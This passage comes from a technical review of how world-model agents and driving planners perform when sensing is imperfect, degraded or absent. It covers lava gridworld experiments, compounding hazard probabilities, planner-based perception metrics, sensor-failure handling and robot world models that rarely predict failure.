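The agent with the true rules earned less reward but reached the goal more often, in 90% of 30 episodes compared with 83% for the agent with the learned model. Since failed episodes earn almost nothing, the agent with the learned model must have reached the goal faster when it succeeded. A death and a timeout both earn zero, so neither the rewards nor the win rates show how many episodes ended in death.

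Half of the final Lava programs wrongly treated lava as a wall that the agent cannot enter, as the look-up table did in the earlier lava example. Agents with these programs still scored 0.457 on average, compared with 0.514 for agents with exact programs. Six and colleagues explain why the error does little harm. If the goal is d steps away, the right move is worth γᵈ, where γ is the discount factor. Walking into lava is worth 0, but the wrong program values it at most at γᵈ⁺¹, because it predicts that the agent will stay in place and lose a step. Both values are below γᵈ, so the planner chooses the same move with either program.

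That argument depends on the agent knowing which cells are lava. Suppose it is unsure about the cell ahead, which is lava with probability p. A detour takes 4 extra moves, and bumping into a wall wastes 1. An agent that believes lava acts like a wall expects to waste 5 moves if the cell is lava, 1 on the bump and 4 on the detour. Its expected loss from trying the cell is therefore 5p moves, so it will try whenever p is below 80%. This false belief is harmless with perfect sensing but can kill the agent when sensing is poor.

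Other agents did worse on Lava with the same 3 by 3 view. A model-free agent with memory won 15% of episodes after 1,000 training episodes. DreamerV3, which learns a latent world model, won none when it started from scratch and 39% when it also had the recorded episodes. But these agents had no description of the task, whereas the language model was told to expect a wall of lava with one gap. Without any description, Pinductor scored zero on Lava in a smaller test.

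### Small error rates over many encounters

A sensor that rarely fails can still dominate the risk. Suppose an agent's sensors miss 1% of hazards, half of the missed hazards lie on its path, and its planner fails to avoid 0.1% of the hazards that the sensors detect. The chance of catastrophe in one encounter is

0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00599

Over 100 independent encounters, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − 0.00599)¹⁰⁰, or about 45%. With perfect sensing, it would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, so a test with perfect sensing would miss most of the danger. With a perfect planner but imperfect sensing, the chance would still be about 39%.

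Real sensing errors are rarely independent. Fog or a dirty lens can cause many misses on one trip and none on the next. In the table, the average miss rate is always 1%, but the misses are distributed differently across trips of 100 encounters each.

| How the misses are spread | Risk on a bad trip | Risk averaged over all trips |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all trips | – | 45% |
| 10% of trips, with 10% of hazards missed on each | 99.5% | 19% |
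| 1% of trips, with every hazard missed | nearly 100% | 10% |

When perception errors cluster in certain trips instead of being spread evenly, a smaller share of trips end in catastrophe, because each trip can do so only once. But the trips with clustered errors are almost certain to fail, and if a whole fleet drives in the same fog, those trips all happen at once.

Repeated observations help only if their errors differ. If an agent had an independent 1% chance of missing a hazard each time it looked, the chance of missing it three times in a row would be one in a million. But a pedestrian behind a parked truck is hidden in every frame until the view changes, so extra frames don't help before then.

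The planner's choices also break independence. It steers towards space that looks empty, including space where a hazard was missed, so more than half of the missed hazards may end up on its path. If the share were 90%, the risk over 100 independent encounters would rise from 45% to 63%. Planners favour a world model's mistakes for the same reason.

### Planning on a belief or on a best guess

An agent can reduce the damage from uncertain sensing by planning with the probabilities of all the states it might be in, instead of only the most likely one. Suppose the penalty is 100 for stepping into lava and 4 for taking a detour. If the cell ahead is lava with probability p, the average penalty for going straight is 100p, so the detour is better whenever p exceeds 4%.

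An agent that plans on its best guess treats a 30% chance of lava as no lava and walks on, for an average penalty of 30. It acts the same as an agent that plans with the full probability when lava is very unlikely or more likely than not. Between 4% and 50%, the two differ because the best-guess agent ignores a risk that its sensors detected.

An agent can also use a belief to decide when to look again. If a second look carries a penalty of 1 and settles the question, then at p = 30% the average penalty for looking first is 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2, which is less than the penalty for the detour. An agent that has already rounded the risk to zero has no reason to look. This fits the gridworld tuning results, where extra credit for reducing uncertainty raised Pinductor's rewards but did not noticeably help POMDP Coder.

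Planning on a belief works only if the probabilities are about right, which requires a calibrated detector and enough particles. If a hazard has a 5% probability and the agent draws ten particles independently, the hazard is absent from all ten about 60% of the time. The agent then plans as if the hazard had zero probability, even though its planner is designed to account for small risks.

### Measuring perception errors by their cost

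Developers usually score a perception system by how closely its output matches the scene, but a small error can change a planner's choice when a large one doesn't. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, instead measure errors by their effect on that choice.

They assume that the planner chooses the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a score for how good an outcome is. Let p be the true distribution of possible states, q the distribution that the perception system reports, and a\* the best action under p. For any other action a, the change in the planner's preference is

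Δ(a) = [E_q U(a\*) − E_q U(a)] − [E_p U(a\*) − E_p U(a)]

Here E_q U(a) is the expected utility of action a when states follow q. The final score is the lowest Δ over all actions the planner considered, so it reflects the largest drop in preference for the right action.

In one example, a vehicle 2 metres wide drives down the middle of a road with a traffic cone on it. Hitting the cone carries a penalty of 10, and braking hard carries a penalty of 5. The cone is actually between 2 and 3 metres left of centre, so driving on incurs no penalty and is better than braking by 5. But the perception system places the cone between 0 and 1 metre left of centre, in the vehicle's path, so driving on appears worse than braking by 5. The error shifts the difference between the two options by 10 and reverses the decision.

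In the cone example, an error of 2 metres changed the decision. If the system had placed the cone between 2 and 3 metres to the right, the error would have been 5 metres, but the decision would have stayed the same. Li and Yang split every error into a part that affects the comparison between two actions and a part that doesn't. In this example, the first part makes up only a third of the error's squared size.

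The distance to a missed obstacle can also be a misleading guide to how serious the miss is. Li and Yang simulated a vehicle that travels at 14 m/s, needs about 30 metres to stop, and fails to detect a stationary obstacle at various distances. Under two existing measures, the miss was worse the closer the obstacle was. Under their own measure, a miss at 30 metres was the worst, because the vehicle could have just avoided the collision if it had detected the obstacle. At 20 metres, it would have crashed even with perfect detection. Their measure is a sensible way to judge one moment, but it can understate the failure of a system that should have detected the nearer obstacle earlier.

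Li and Yang also asked ten drivers to judge 258 pairs of real scenes in which their measure and another disagreed about which error was worse. The drivers agreed with Li and Yang's measure 82% of the time when the other was a standard detection score, and 61% of the time when it was PKL, which measures how much the planned path changes. During training, the detection score tended to keep improving over 15 rounds, but neither planner-based measure improved much after the seventh.

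Every such score depends on the planner used to compute it. If the planner penalizes hitting a cyclist too lightly, failing to detect a cyclist will count as a minor error. Li and Yang therefore advise developers to verify the planner first and to compare only scores that come from the same planner.

### Experts that see through occlusions

Perfect sensing can also cause problems during training. Developers often build an expert driver that reads the simulator's true state, then train a student to copy it from camera images. The expert may brake for a pedestrian hidden behind a truck when nothing in the student's image shows why.

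Suppose 5% of parked trucks hide a pedestrian. The expert brakes at those trucks and passes the others at full speed. All the trucks look alike to the student, so if it copies the most common response, it will pass every one at full speed. A careful driver without the expert's knowledge would slow down at every truck, but the expert never demonstrates this because it is never uncertain.

Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, used the driving simulator CARLA to test how much it matters when an expert can see more than the student trained on its data. They rewrote an existing expert so that it ignores road users outside the student's camera view and accounts for limited visibility. The new expert is also more cautious. It brakes near visible hazards even when it predicts no collision, slows down at night and in heavy rain, and leaves more room for oncoming traffic when it turns. They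 then trained the same student on the same amount of data from each expert.

The driving score in the table is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor that shrinks with each infraction. Bench2Drive routes are about 150 metres long and Longest6 routes about 2 kilometres.

| Driver | Longest6 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Student trained on the original expert | 22.5 | 83.6 |
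| Same student trained on the rewritten expert | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Redesigned student, best version | 62 | 95.2 |
| Original expert | 73 | 97.0 |
| Rewritten expert | 73 | 96.8 |

The two experts drive about equally well, so the student's improvement came from demonstrations it could follow. The gain is much larger on the long routes, where the student has more chances to make a mistake and every infraction lowers the score further.

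The redesigned student also had more training data and better information about its route, so its gain is not all due to sensing. A separate test with a smaller network isolated the effect of the sensors. Adding lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, to six cameras raised the score from 43 to 52 on Longest6 and from 91.6 to 94.7 on Bench2Drive. The Longest6 result with lidar varied by about 7 points, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

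Even the best student is less reliable than its Bench2Drive score suggests. It finished 86.8% of the routes without an infraction, compared with 96.6% for the rewritten expert.

The gap between the expert and the student was far wider in an unfamiliar town. On routes averaging 12 kilometres, the original expert scored 58.5, adjusted for distance. The student scored 14.7 when its training data included the town and 4.0 when it did not. The student lost about 11 points when the town was unfamiliar, but it was already 44 points behind the expert in a town it knew. Sensing explains only part of that 44-point gap, because the expert also follows hand-written rules and has a detailed route.

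### When exact input is not enough

An agent with exact input may still be unsafe. When Çağatan and Zhao gave language models the complete text grid of the lava world, nearly every action was valid, so the models could follow the game's rules. A success earns about 40 points and a failure loses 50 to 55, so GPT-5-mini's average of −34 implies that it reached the goal in roughly a fifth of its episodes. The best model tested, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, must have succeeded in about half.

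Çağatan and Zhao trace the failed episode described earlier to a counting error. The model could not reliably tell which column a character in the text belonged to, so it misjudged its own position. Smaller models learned to solve this task, so training can probably correct the weakness, at least for a particular grid.

Six and colleagues found something similar with Qwen 3.6 Plus, a model from 2026. They let it choose actions directly, without a separate world model or planner, and tested it with both partial observations and the true state. The true state raised its win rate from 13% to 63% on medium MineSweeper and from 50% to 97% on Block. On Lava, however, it won 3 of 30 episodes with partial observations and none with the true state. That difference is small, but the agent clearly failed on Lava even with exact input.

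Driving planners provide a larger test. nuPlan, a widely used driving simulator, gives each planner the positions of nearby road users directly, without cameras or other sensors. Its standard simulated traffic follows the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple rule for keeping distance from the car ahead. IDM cars ignore vehicles in neighbouring lanes, so they don't react when the tested car tries to merge.

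Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, replaced this traffic with SMART, a model that learned to drive from recordings of real traffic. They tested 14 planners, which scored zero on any scene where they caused a collision or left the road. In ordinary scenes, most scores fell only slightly. Planners that learned by imitating human drivers lost 5.2 points on average, and rule-based planners lost 2.0. In a set of harder scenes, the imitation-trained planners lost less than the rule-based ones, 2.8 points against 4.5.

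The worst failures came in lane changes, which Hagedorn and colleagues tested in scenes with extra vehicles. The table shows some of the scores with SMART traffic.

| Planner | How it works | Light traffic | Medium traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Rules | 59 | 58 | 53 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 62 | 54 | 46 |
| PlanCNN | Imitation | 56 | 12 | 0 |
| GC-PGP | Imitation | 35 | 10 | 0 |
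| PlanTF | Imitation | 34 | 37 | 42 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 21 | 40 | 27 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 69 | 49 | 29 |

PlanCNN's and GC-PGP's scores fall sharply as traffic gets denser, while those of the rule-based planners decline gradually. In dense traffic a safe lane change is often impossible, and the rule-based planners tend to stay in their lane, so they make less progress but avoid a crash. PlanTF improves as traffic gets denser, and Diffusion Planner does better in dense traffic than in light, so the results only partly support Hagedorn and colleagues' conclusion that all learned planners degrade abruptly beyond their limits. Each level of traffic has only ten scenes, so one collision can change a score by several points.

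CaRL shows how a planner can depend on the traffic it trained with. According to *CaRL* (2025), the planner learned by trial and error in the simulator, and an improved version was the first purely learned planner to beat PDM-Closed in both of nuPlan's standard traffic modes. It also scored highest with SMART traffic in ordinary and harder scenes. But it had trained among IDM cars, and in the dense lane changes its score dropped from 66 with IDM traffic to 29 with SMART.

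The results also depend on which learned traffic model researchers choose. *nuPlan-R* (2025) used a different model from SMART and found that learned planners clearly improved, especially in the harder scenes, where imitation planners had done worse with SMART. A drop in score when the traffic changes is therefore weak evidence about how a planner would behave on a real road, where it would also have to locate other vehicles with its own sensors.

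## What happens as sensors degrade or fail

Agents that rely on sensors usually do worse than agents given the true state, even when the sensors work as designed. Sensors also degrade in use as lenses collect dirt, cables work loose and software falls behind. The danger depends on the kind of error and on whether the agent can tell that something is wrong.

### Six kinds of sensor error

Suppose a vehicle approaches a wall at 10 m/s and measures the distance ten times per second. Before each reading, it predicts the distance from its last estimate and its own speed. It then moves the estimate part of the way towards the reading:

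new estimate = prediction + k · (reading − prediction)

The table shows what happens with k = 0.2.

| Kind of error | Example | Effect on the estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Readings scatter around the true distance with a standard deviation of 1 m | Scatters by about 0.33 m |
| Bias | Every reading is 1 m too long | 0.89 m too long after ten readings, then approaches 1 m |
| Delay | Every reading is 0.3 s old | Approaches 3 m too long |
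| Occlusion | A truck hides the wall from a working sensor | Depends on prediction alone, so a 2% speed error adds 0.2 m every second |
| Total failure | The sensor reports its maximum range of 100 m when the wall is 30 m away | Jumps to 44 m after one reading and keeps rising |
| Harmless change of appearance | Someone paints the wall red | None with a laser sensor, but a camera-based model may misplace the wall |

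Averaging removes most of the random noise but none of the bias or delay. The vehicle in the earlier braking example needs 15 metres to stop, 5 before the brakes act and 10 while braking at 5 m/s². With a 0.3-second delay in its readings, it starts to respond only 12 metres from the wall. That leaves 7 metres for braking, so it hits the wall at about 5.5 m/s.

Bias and delay also become harder to notice over time. When the 1-metre bias first appears, the reading and the prediction differ by a metre. After ten readings they differ by 11 centimetres, because the agent has absorbed the error into its estimate. An alarm that responds to this difference would therefore miss the fault unless it sounded early.

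A smaller k would suppress more noise but also slow the response to a real obstacle. Even with k = 0.2, three readings move the estimate only about halfway to a new value.

### From one bad image to later predictions

World models that work from images update a latent state in a similar way. DreamerV3 splits this state into a memory h and a description z of the current scene:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

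ẑ_t ~ p(ẑ_t | h_t)

z_t ~ q(z_t | h_t, x_t)

The first line updates the memory from the previous memory, scene and action. The second predicts the present scene before the agent observes it, and the third revises that prediction using the new observation x_t. A corrupted observation therefore changes z_t, which changes h_{t+1} and every prediction that follows.

The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that acting on a wrong prediction changes what the agent observes next, which can affect its later estimates of the state.

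Delayed images are especially hard to detect because each one looks normal. *When World Models Lie* (2026) tested safety filters on a real robot that had to tip a tomato from a pan into a bin. When the observations were out of date, a filter that relied on the world model's uncertainty prevented far fewer failures. The paper hypothesizes that old images lead to wrong predictions that still resemble the training data, so the model's uncertainty stays low and the filter rarely intervenes. A filter that compared predictions with what happened next kept working in many more cases.

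### When only the colours change

An accurate image can still mislead a world model. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) tested this on Push-T, a simulated manipulation task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. The task has no lethal hazards, so a failure means only that the block ended up in the wrong place.

The table gives success rates for three world models that plan towards a picture of the goal, tested after one change at a time with no further training. LeWorldModel and PLDM learn their own image encoders, while DINO-WM uses a general-purpose encoder that stays fixed.

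| What changed | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Background colour | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Agent's colour | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Block's colour | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Target's colour | 14% | 10% | 20% |
| Agent's size | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Agent's shape | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| Block's shape | 12% | 14% | 8% |

A new background colour cut the success rates of LeWorldModel and PLDM from about half to 6%, even though it doesn't affect how the block moves. New sizes and shapes can change the physics of pushing as well as the scene's appearance, but PLDM did as well with a new agent shape as without one.

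DINO-WM seems less sensitive to colour, but its success rate was only 20% to begin with. Its drop to 10% could be chance, because nearly all the percentages are multiples of two, which suggests only 50 trials per condition.

The models' success rates in the table were already lower before any colour changed, because those tests used positions recorded from an agent that moved at random. With positions from expert demonstrations like those in training, LeWorldModel succeeded in 94% of trials, PLDM in 78% and DINO-WM in 92%.

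The planner carried out 25 steps between observations and had at most 50 steps in total, so it could correct its course only once. An agent that observes more often might cope better.

LeWorldModel still worked on backgrounds close to the original white and on shades of green, the colour of the target. It failed on strong reds, blues and purples. Maes and colleagues conclude that the model had learned particular colour contrasts instead of the geometry of the task.

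Covering parts of the image with a few distracting squares did little harm, but success fell faster and faster as the number of squares grew.

Monitoring prediction errors may not be enough to spot such failures. In four sets of 256 trials, Maes and colleagues found that errors grew as conditions moved away from training, but within each set, successful and failed plans had similar errors. As in Sokoban, the average error over the whole scene is a poor measure of the error in the few predictions that decide the outcome.

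### Choosing which sensors to trust

An agent with several sensors can ignore the ones that seem to be faulty. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, identify them by how far an observation changes what DreamerV3 had predicted. They call this quantity surprise:

surprise = KL[ q(z_t | h_t, x_t) ‖ p(z_t | h_t) ] = Σ q(z) · ln( q(z) / p(z) )

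Here p gives the probability of each possible scene before the agent looks, and q gives the probability afterwards. Suppose the model predicts a 95% chance that the road is clear. An image that lowers this to 90% produces a surprise of about 0.02, while one that lowers it to 5% produces a surprise of about 2.65.

At each step, the agent selects its sensors as follows:

1. Compute the surprise for each sensor alone, with the others blanked out.
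2. Rank the sensors from most to least surprising.
3. Blank out the most surprising sensor, then the next as well, and so on, computing the surprise each time.
4. Act on the latent state with the lowest surprise found in steps 1 and 3.

With seven sensors, this method takes 14 calculations, compared with 128 for testing every combination, and it performed about as well in the tests. A missing sensor would normally register as surprising in itself, so Zollicoffer and colleagues blanked out random sensors during training to teach the model to handle gaps.

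The method was tested in CARLA on three driving tasks, with up to five failed sensors. The failures were random noise, glare, unstable brightness and delay. The unmodified agent's score fell fastest, often to zero or below. An agent trained with random gaps but no way to choose its sensors did better, though glare and delay still caused it trouble. The score of the agent that selected its sensors fell least, but delay reduced every agent's score.

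At least one sensor always stayed intact, and four of the agent's seven inputs were top-down maps drawn by the simulator. If one of these maps stays intact, the agent still has nearly perfect information about the road, which a real car would not have. The results therefore show that the method can find a good input among bad ones, but not that it can drive when every input is poor.

In Safety Gymnasium, the agent had three overlapping camera views, including one from above. It had to reach goals or press buttons, and touching a hazard added to a cost recorded separately from the score. Sensor selection gave the highest scores under most kinds of failure and a competitive ratio of score to cost. But an agent could double both its score and its cost without changing this ratio, so the ratio is a weak measure of safety.

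The method also assumes that surprising information is wrong. A pedestrian who steps into the road is surprising too, so the agent could discard a real hazard as noise.

### Acting without a usable sensor

An agent with only one sensor can fall back on its predictions when that sensor degrades or fails. In Zollicoffer and colleagues' method, the agent reconstructs each image without using its memory. If the reconstruction error is more than five standard deviations above normal, the agent uses its memory to clean up the image and checks again. If the image still fails, the agent ignores it and acts on the predicted latent state. When a usable image arrives, the agent resets its memory to match it.

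On a four-lane road in CARLA, this agent scored higher than the alternatives under every type of corruption tested. Corrupting more of the images hurt performance more than making the corruption stronger. This makes sense because predictions can fill in for a few bad images but get worse over a long run of them. If failures are independent, the chance that any given ten images in a row are all bad is about 6% when 75% of images are bad, and about 26% when 87.5% are.

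The agent also needs to recognise corruption it has never seen. Zollicoffer and colleagues compared two other tests for rejecting images when 75% of the images were corrupted: the surprise measure and a classifier trained to recognise random noise. The table gives average driving scores.

| Corruption | Noise classifier | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 572 | 242 |
| Colour fringes | −188 | 106 |
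| Unstable brightness | −466 | 72 |
| Glare | −578 | 100 |
| Occlusion | 484 | 276 |

The classifier was much better on the noise it had trained on and also did well on occlusion, but it failed on the other three. Surprise was mediocre throughout but never disastrous. The scores varied widely, so only the larger differences are reliable.

Prediction works best when a sensor fails briefly and others remain. In *From Pixels to Cooperation* (2025), a team of agents used sound as well as images, and one agent lost its sound input in half of the steps. The team's success rate fell only from 91.4% to 85.2%, because the world model kept its estimate of the target during each gap. A simpler world model that just joined the sensor inputs succeeded in 30.9% of trials.

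In *Flying on Imagination*, Zanatta, Malczyk and Alexis (2026) flew a real drone whose policy periodically had to rely on predictions instead of sensor measurements. They trained DreamerV3 in a simulated room to predict the drone's position, motion and depth images, which show the distance to each visible surface. During the flight, the policy alternated between 2.5 seconds of real measurements and 5 seconds of only the model's predictions. A separate autopilot handled the low-level control.

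The drone flew 24.7 metres along a corridor with obstacles in 27.9 seconds without a collision. It relied on predictions instead of sensor data for 66% of the time and 76% of the distance. These figures imply an average speed of about 1 m/s without sensing and 0.6 m/s with it, so the drone did not slow down when it lost sensing. It travelled about 5 metres during each 5-second gap in sensing.

The error in the predicted depth images rose from 0.030 in the first half-second of a gap in measurements to 0.048 after five seconds, and fell again when the measurements returned. In a shorter test, the drone flew towards a target 12 metres away after a single 2.5-second look and arrived without a collision. All four versions of the model, each trained on a different set of layouts, completed this flight.

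These flights are evidence that a world model can retain information about static obstacles for several seconds. The researchers switched the measurements off cleanly, so the drone did not have to detect false readings. The predictions also could not have revealed a person who walked into the corridor during a gap in the measurements.

With working sensors, the layouts used in training clearly affected performance. In an L-shaped corridor with unfamiliar industrial objects, the version trained on one fixed layout failed all three flights, while the other three versions succeeded every time.

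### Updating the model during use

If a change in a sensor lasts, an agent can adjust its world model instead of waiting for the sensor to recover. After every action, *AdaJEPA* (2026) compares the predicted latent state with the one computed from the next image, makes one small correction to the model, and plans again. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) applies a related idea to changes in how objects or motors behave, and keeps learning over hundreds of episodes.

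Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026), in *Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction*, argue that this kind of correction is too narrow. The agent learns only about the actions it takes, so it can remain wrong about a better action that it never tries. They add a term that favours models in which the candidate plans come closer to the goal:

loss = prediction error + α · predicted distance to the goal

The weight α sets how optimistic the model becomes. Mete and colleagues tested the method with seven image corruptions: blur, speckled noise, darkening, changes to contrast, hue and gamma (the brightness curve), and a shift of the whole image. The table gives success rates when the agent updates only the part of the model that predicts the next state.

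| World model and task | Clean images, no updates | Corrupted images, no updates | Corrupted images, prediction error only | Corrupted images, with optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, Push-T | 80.0% | 58.5% | 62.4% | 68.5% |
| LeWorldModel, reaching with an arm | 98.4% | 52.8% | 60.3% | 70.8% |
| LeWorldModel, two rooms | 93.6% | 61.0% | 57.6% | 57.2% |
| Temporal straightening, Push-T | 68.4% | 47.8% | 58.3% | 74.0% |
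| DINO-WM, Push-T | 76.7% | 45.3% | 57.1% | 58.8% |

Optimistic updates helped in four of the five cases, but they did not always narrow the gap between clean and corrupted images. On Push-T, they raised LeWorldModel's success by 12 points with clean images (from 80% to 92%) and by 10 points with corrupted images, so the gap did not shrink. On the reaching task, the gap shrank from about 46 points to 29.

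The exception was the two-room task, where both kinds of update lowered success, and Mete and colleagues do not know why. It was the only navigation task with corrupted images, and it is the most relevant to moving safely through an environment.

None of these tasks contains a lethal hazard, and optimism would be risky in one that did. An optimistic model leads the agent either to the goal or to a mistake from which the model can learn, but an agent that steps into lava cannot use what the model learned. Updating the model also cannot restore information that the image no longer contains, such as an obstacle hidden by darkness.

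### Planning with a detector's mistakes

Self-driving systems often have a separate detector that turns camera images into a list of nearby objects. The detector may miss a pedestrian, report one car twice or misplace a whole row of parked vehicles, and such mistakes do not look like random noise.

In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2025) trained a model to imitate the mistakes of three such detectors. Given the true positions of everything in a real traffic scene, the model generates a list that the detector might have produced. They then took a planner trained on the same detector's output to imitate human drivers, and searched for versions of these mistakes that made its intended path collide with another road user within three seconds.

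The search could move each hidden variable that controls the mistakes by up to 1, 2 or 3 standard deviations from its typical value. The table gives the share of scenes where the planned path led to a collision.

| Detector | Real detector output | Typical imitated mistakes | Worst found within 1 | Worst found within 2 | Worst found within 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40% | 3.56% | 4.27% | 5.09% | 5.88% |
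| BEVFormer | 3.20% | 3.36% | 4.47% | 5.27% | 6.20% |
| StreamPETR | 3.40% | 3.58% | 4.77% | 5.35% | 6.28% |

With BEVFormer, the share of scenes with a collision rose from 3.36% to 6.20%. The planner often braked suddenly, or accelerated when it should have stayed still. The harmful perception errors were no larger than the ordinary errors in DETR3D's real output. Li and Yang also found that the size of a perception error does not reliably predict how much harm it does.

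These rates do not predict how often a car would crash, because Hanselmann and colleagues searched for the worst case. They also checked a single plan against recorded traffic, without driving the car. On the road, the next detection might correct the mistake in time or repeat it.

### Reading a degradation curve

A degradation curve plots performance against the severity of a sensor error. Sharma and Precup (2026), in *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure*, produce one by adding random noise to the true state:

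observation = true state + ε, where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

Raising σ makes every measurement less precise while the environment stays the same. On the simple task of balancing a pole on a cart, their method's lead over the alternatives grew when they doubled σ from 0.025 to 0.05. Their method considers the whole spread of predicted states, whereas one of the alternatives uses only the average. Like that alternative, an agent that plans on its best guess ignores the spread around it. If it estimates that it is 0.5 metres from the edge of a cliff, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, it ignores a 16% chance that it is already over the edge.

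The agents trained with the same noise they faced in testing, so the results show how well an agent can learn to act with a poor sensor, not how it reacts when a good one suddenly fails. Sharma and Precup also measured only the return, and the task has no hazards.

An agent's initial success rate matters as much as how far it falls, because a small drop can mean either that the agent is robust or that it rarely succeeded to begin with. With a new background colour, DINO-WM's success rate on Push-T fell by 10 percentage points and LeWorldModel's fell by about 45, but DINO-WM was already failing in most trials before the change.

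The shape of the curve also affects which tests a developer needs. Suppose success falls by 0.5 · n² percentage points when n squares cover parts of the image, similar to the accelerating decline on Push-T. Five squares in every image would then reduce success by 12.5 points. If half of the images had ten squares and the rest had none, the average would still be five, but success would fall by 25 points, so a test with five squares in every image would miss half of the loss.

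Average reward can completely hide a rise in collisions. The invented example below uses the lava world's points: 42 for a success, −53 for a quick death and −100 for a timeout. Without noise, the agent sometimes gets stuck beside the lava. As noise increases, it gets stuck less often but steps into the lava more often.

| Sensor noise | Successes | Catastrophes | Timeouts | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
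| None | 80 | 2 | 18 | 14.5 |
| Low | 78 | 6 | 16 | 13.6 |
| Medium | 76 | 12 | 12 | 13.6 |
| High | 74 | 18 | 8 | 13.5 |

The mean return falls by only one point while deaths increase ninefold. The success rate also reflects little of this increase, because most of the new deaths replace timeouts. In Zanatta and colleagues' drone simulations, by contrast, at most 1% of flights timed out, so nearly all of the drop in success came from crashes.

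A developer therefore needs to plot catastrophes separately from mean return. If the developer accepts at most 10 deaths in 100 episodes, the agent in the example has to stop or slow down once noise reaches some level between low and medium, even though the mean return is flat in that range.

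## Hazards of a kind absent from training

Even with perfect sensors, an agent can walk into a hazard of a kind it never met in training. Suppose an agent has trained on floor, walls and lava, and a new map contains a pool of acid. The training data would be the same whether acid is harmless or deadly, so the same learning program would produce the same world model, and the planner would choose the same route. A route through the acid kills the agent if acid is deadly, and a route around it wastes moves if acid is harmless. A longer horizon or a wider search would not help, because every extra plan would rely on the same uninformed prediction about acid.

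The result then depends on what the agent assumes about things it has never seen. As with the unreliable sensor in the lava world, the direct route across the acid is worthwhile only if the chance that the acid kills the agent is below about 4%. The developer cannot estimate that chance from the training data, so the agent has to rely on an assumption, which the developer may build in deliberately or by accident. For example, a look-up table that predicts "no change" for unknown patterns contains an accidental assumption. An agent that assumes everything unfamiliar is deadly will avoid the acid, but it will also avoid harmless things it has not seen before, such as a new carpet.

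### Four ways to meet a new hazard

Whether a new kind of hazard causes harm depends on how far information about it gets through the agent's sensors, world model and planner.

| Case | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard resembles a known one | The acid is red and glows like lava | The agent goes around it, but would also go around a harmless red floor |
| The agent treats it as a generic obstacle | A crate has fallen into a corridor | The agent goes around it without predicting what contact would do |
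| The agent does not detect it | The acid is clear and looks like wet floor | The agent walks into it |
| The agent detects it, but its action does not change | A car's software registers a stopped truck and keeps its speed | The car hits the truck |

An agent may fail to detect an unfamiliar hazard, or it may detect the hazard and carry on. These failures need different repairs, since better sensors can help only with the first. Avoiding harm in one test does not guarantee safety in the next. For example, an agent that treats a fallen power line as a generic obstacle may step over it.

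The data can also lack an outcome rather than an object. For example, a driving model may have trained on thousands of trucks but no crashes into them, so it has no data on what happens when the car fails to stop.

### Robot models that rarely predict failure

Recordings made to teach robots mostly show tasks going well. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, give a simple proof of why such data may teach a world model little about actions. Suppose the recordings always pair a situation x with the same action π(x). For any predictor f(x, a) that takes the action into account, there is another that ignores it:

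h(x) = f(x, π(x))

The model that accounts for actions and the one that ignores them give the same answer on every training example, so fitting the data does not favour the first. Real networks can still learn something about untried actions from similar situations. The proof therefore shows only that a model can fit the data while ignoring actions.

Xu and colleagues then examined four released robot world models. Their main tests used Cosmos Policy, which works from camera images and gives a planned series of actions a score for success. To test it, they needed action sequences that start the same way but end differently, which they made as follows:

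1. Take a recording of a successful task, such as picking up an object and putting it down.
2. Keep the actions up to a chosen moment, then alter the rest, for example by loosening the grip or releasing too early.
3. Repeat this with weaker and stronger alterations.
4. Carry out each altered sequence in the simulator or on the robot, and record whether it fails.

A failure here means the task is left unfinished, for example because a cup was dropped, and no failure is lethal. On LIBERO-Goal, one of four sets of simulated tabletop tasks, the released model gave successful actions an average score of 0.603 and failing ones 0.601. If a score above 0.5 counts as a prediction of success, the model predicted success for 79% of the 484 failing sequences.

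The repair, CureWM, trains the released model further on the failed sequences, the altered sequences that still succeeded, and the original data. The table compares CureWM with training for the same number of steps on the original data alone. The last column shows how well the scores separate success from failure, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

| Task set | Further training | Failures scored as successes | Successes scored as failures | Separation |
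|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | Original data | 79.6% | 31.0% | 0.50 |
| | CureWM | 30.2% | 38.0% | 0.74 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | Original data | 64.0% | 36.3% | 0.52 |
| | CureWM | 47.7% | 35.0% | 0.63 |
| LIBERO-Object | Original data | 53.9% | 57.4% | 0.47 |
| | CureWM | 37.4% | 59.4% | 0.59 |
| LIBERO-10 | Original data | 2.5% | 99.1% | 0.48 |
| | CureWM | 2.5% | 99.4% | 0.49 |

All of CureWM's altered sequences came from LIBERO-Goal. Their benefit partly carried over to LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Object, but not to LIBERO-10. On LIBERO-10, both models predicted failure for nearly everything, so they missed very few failures, and that count alone would overstate how well they performed.

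Even the LIBERO-Goal result provides little evidence about new kinds of failure, because the test used the same types of alteration as the training. When Xu and colleagues left one type out of training, the improvement carried over to that type unevenly. Only 53 of the 484 failing sequences came from demonstrations absent from the original training data.

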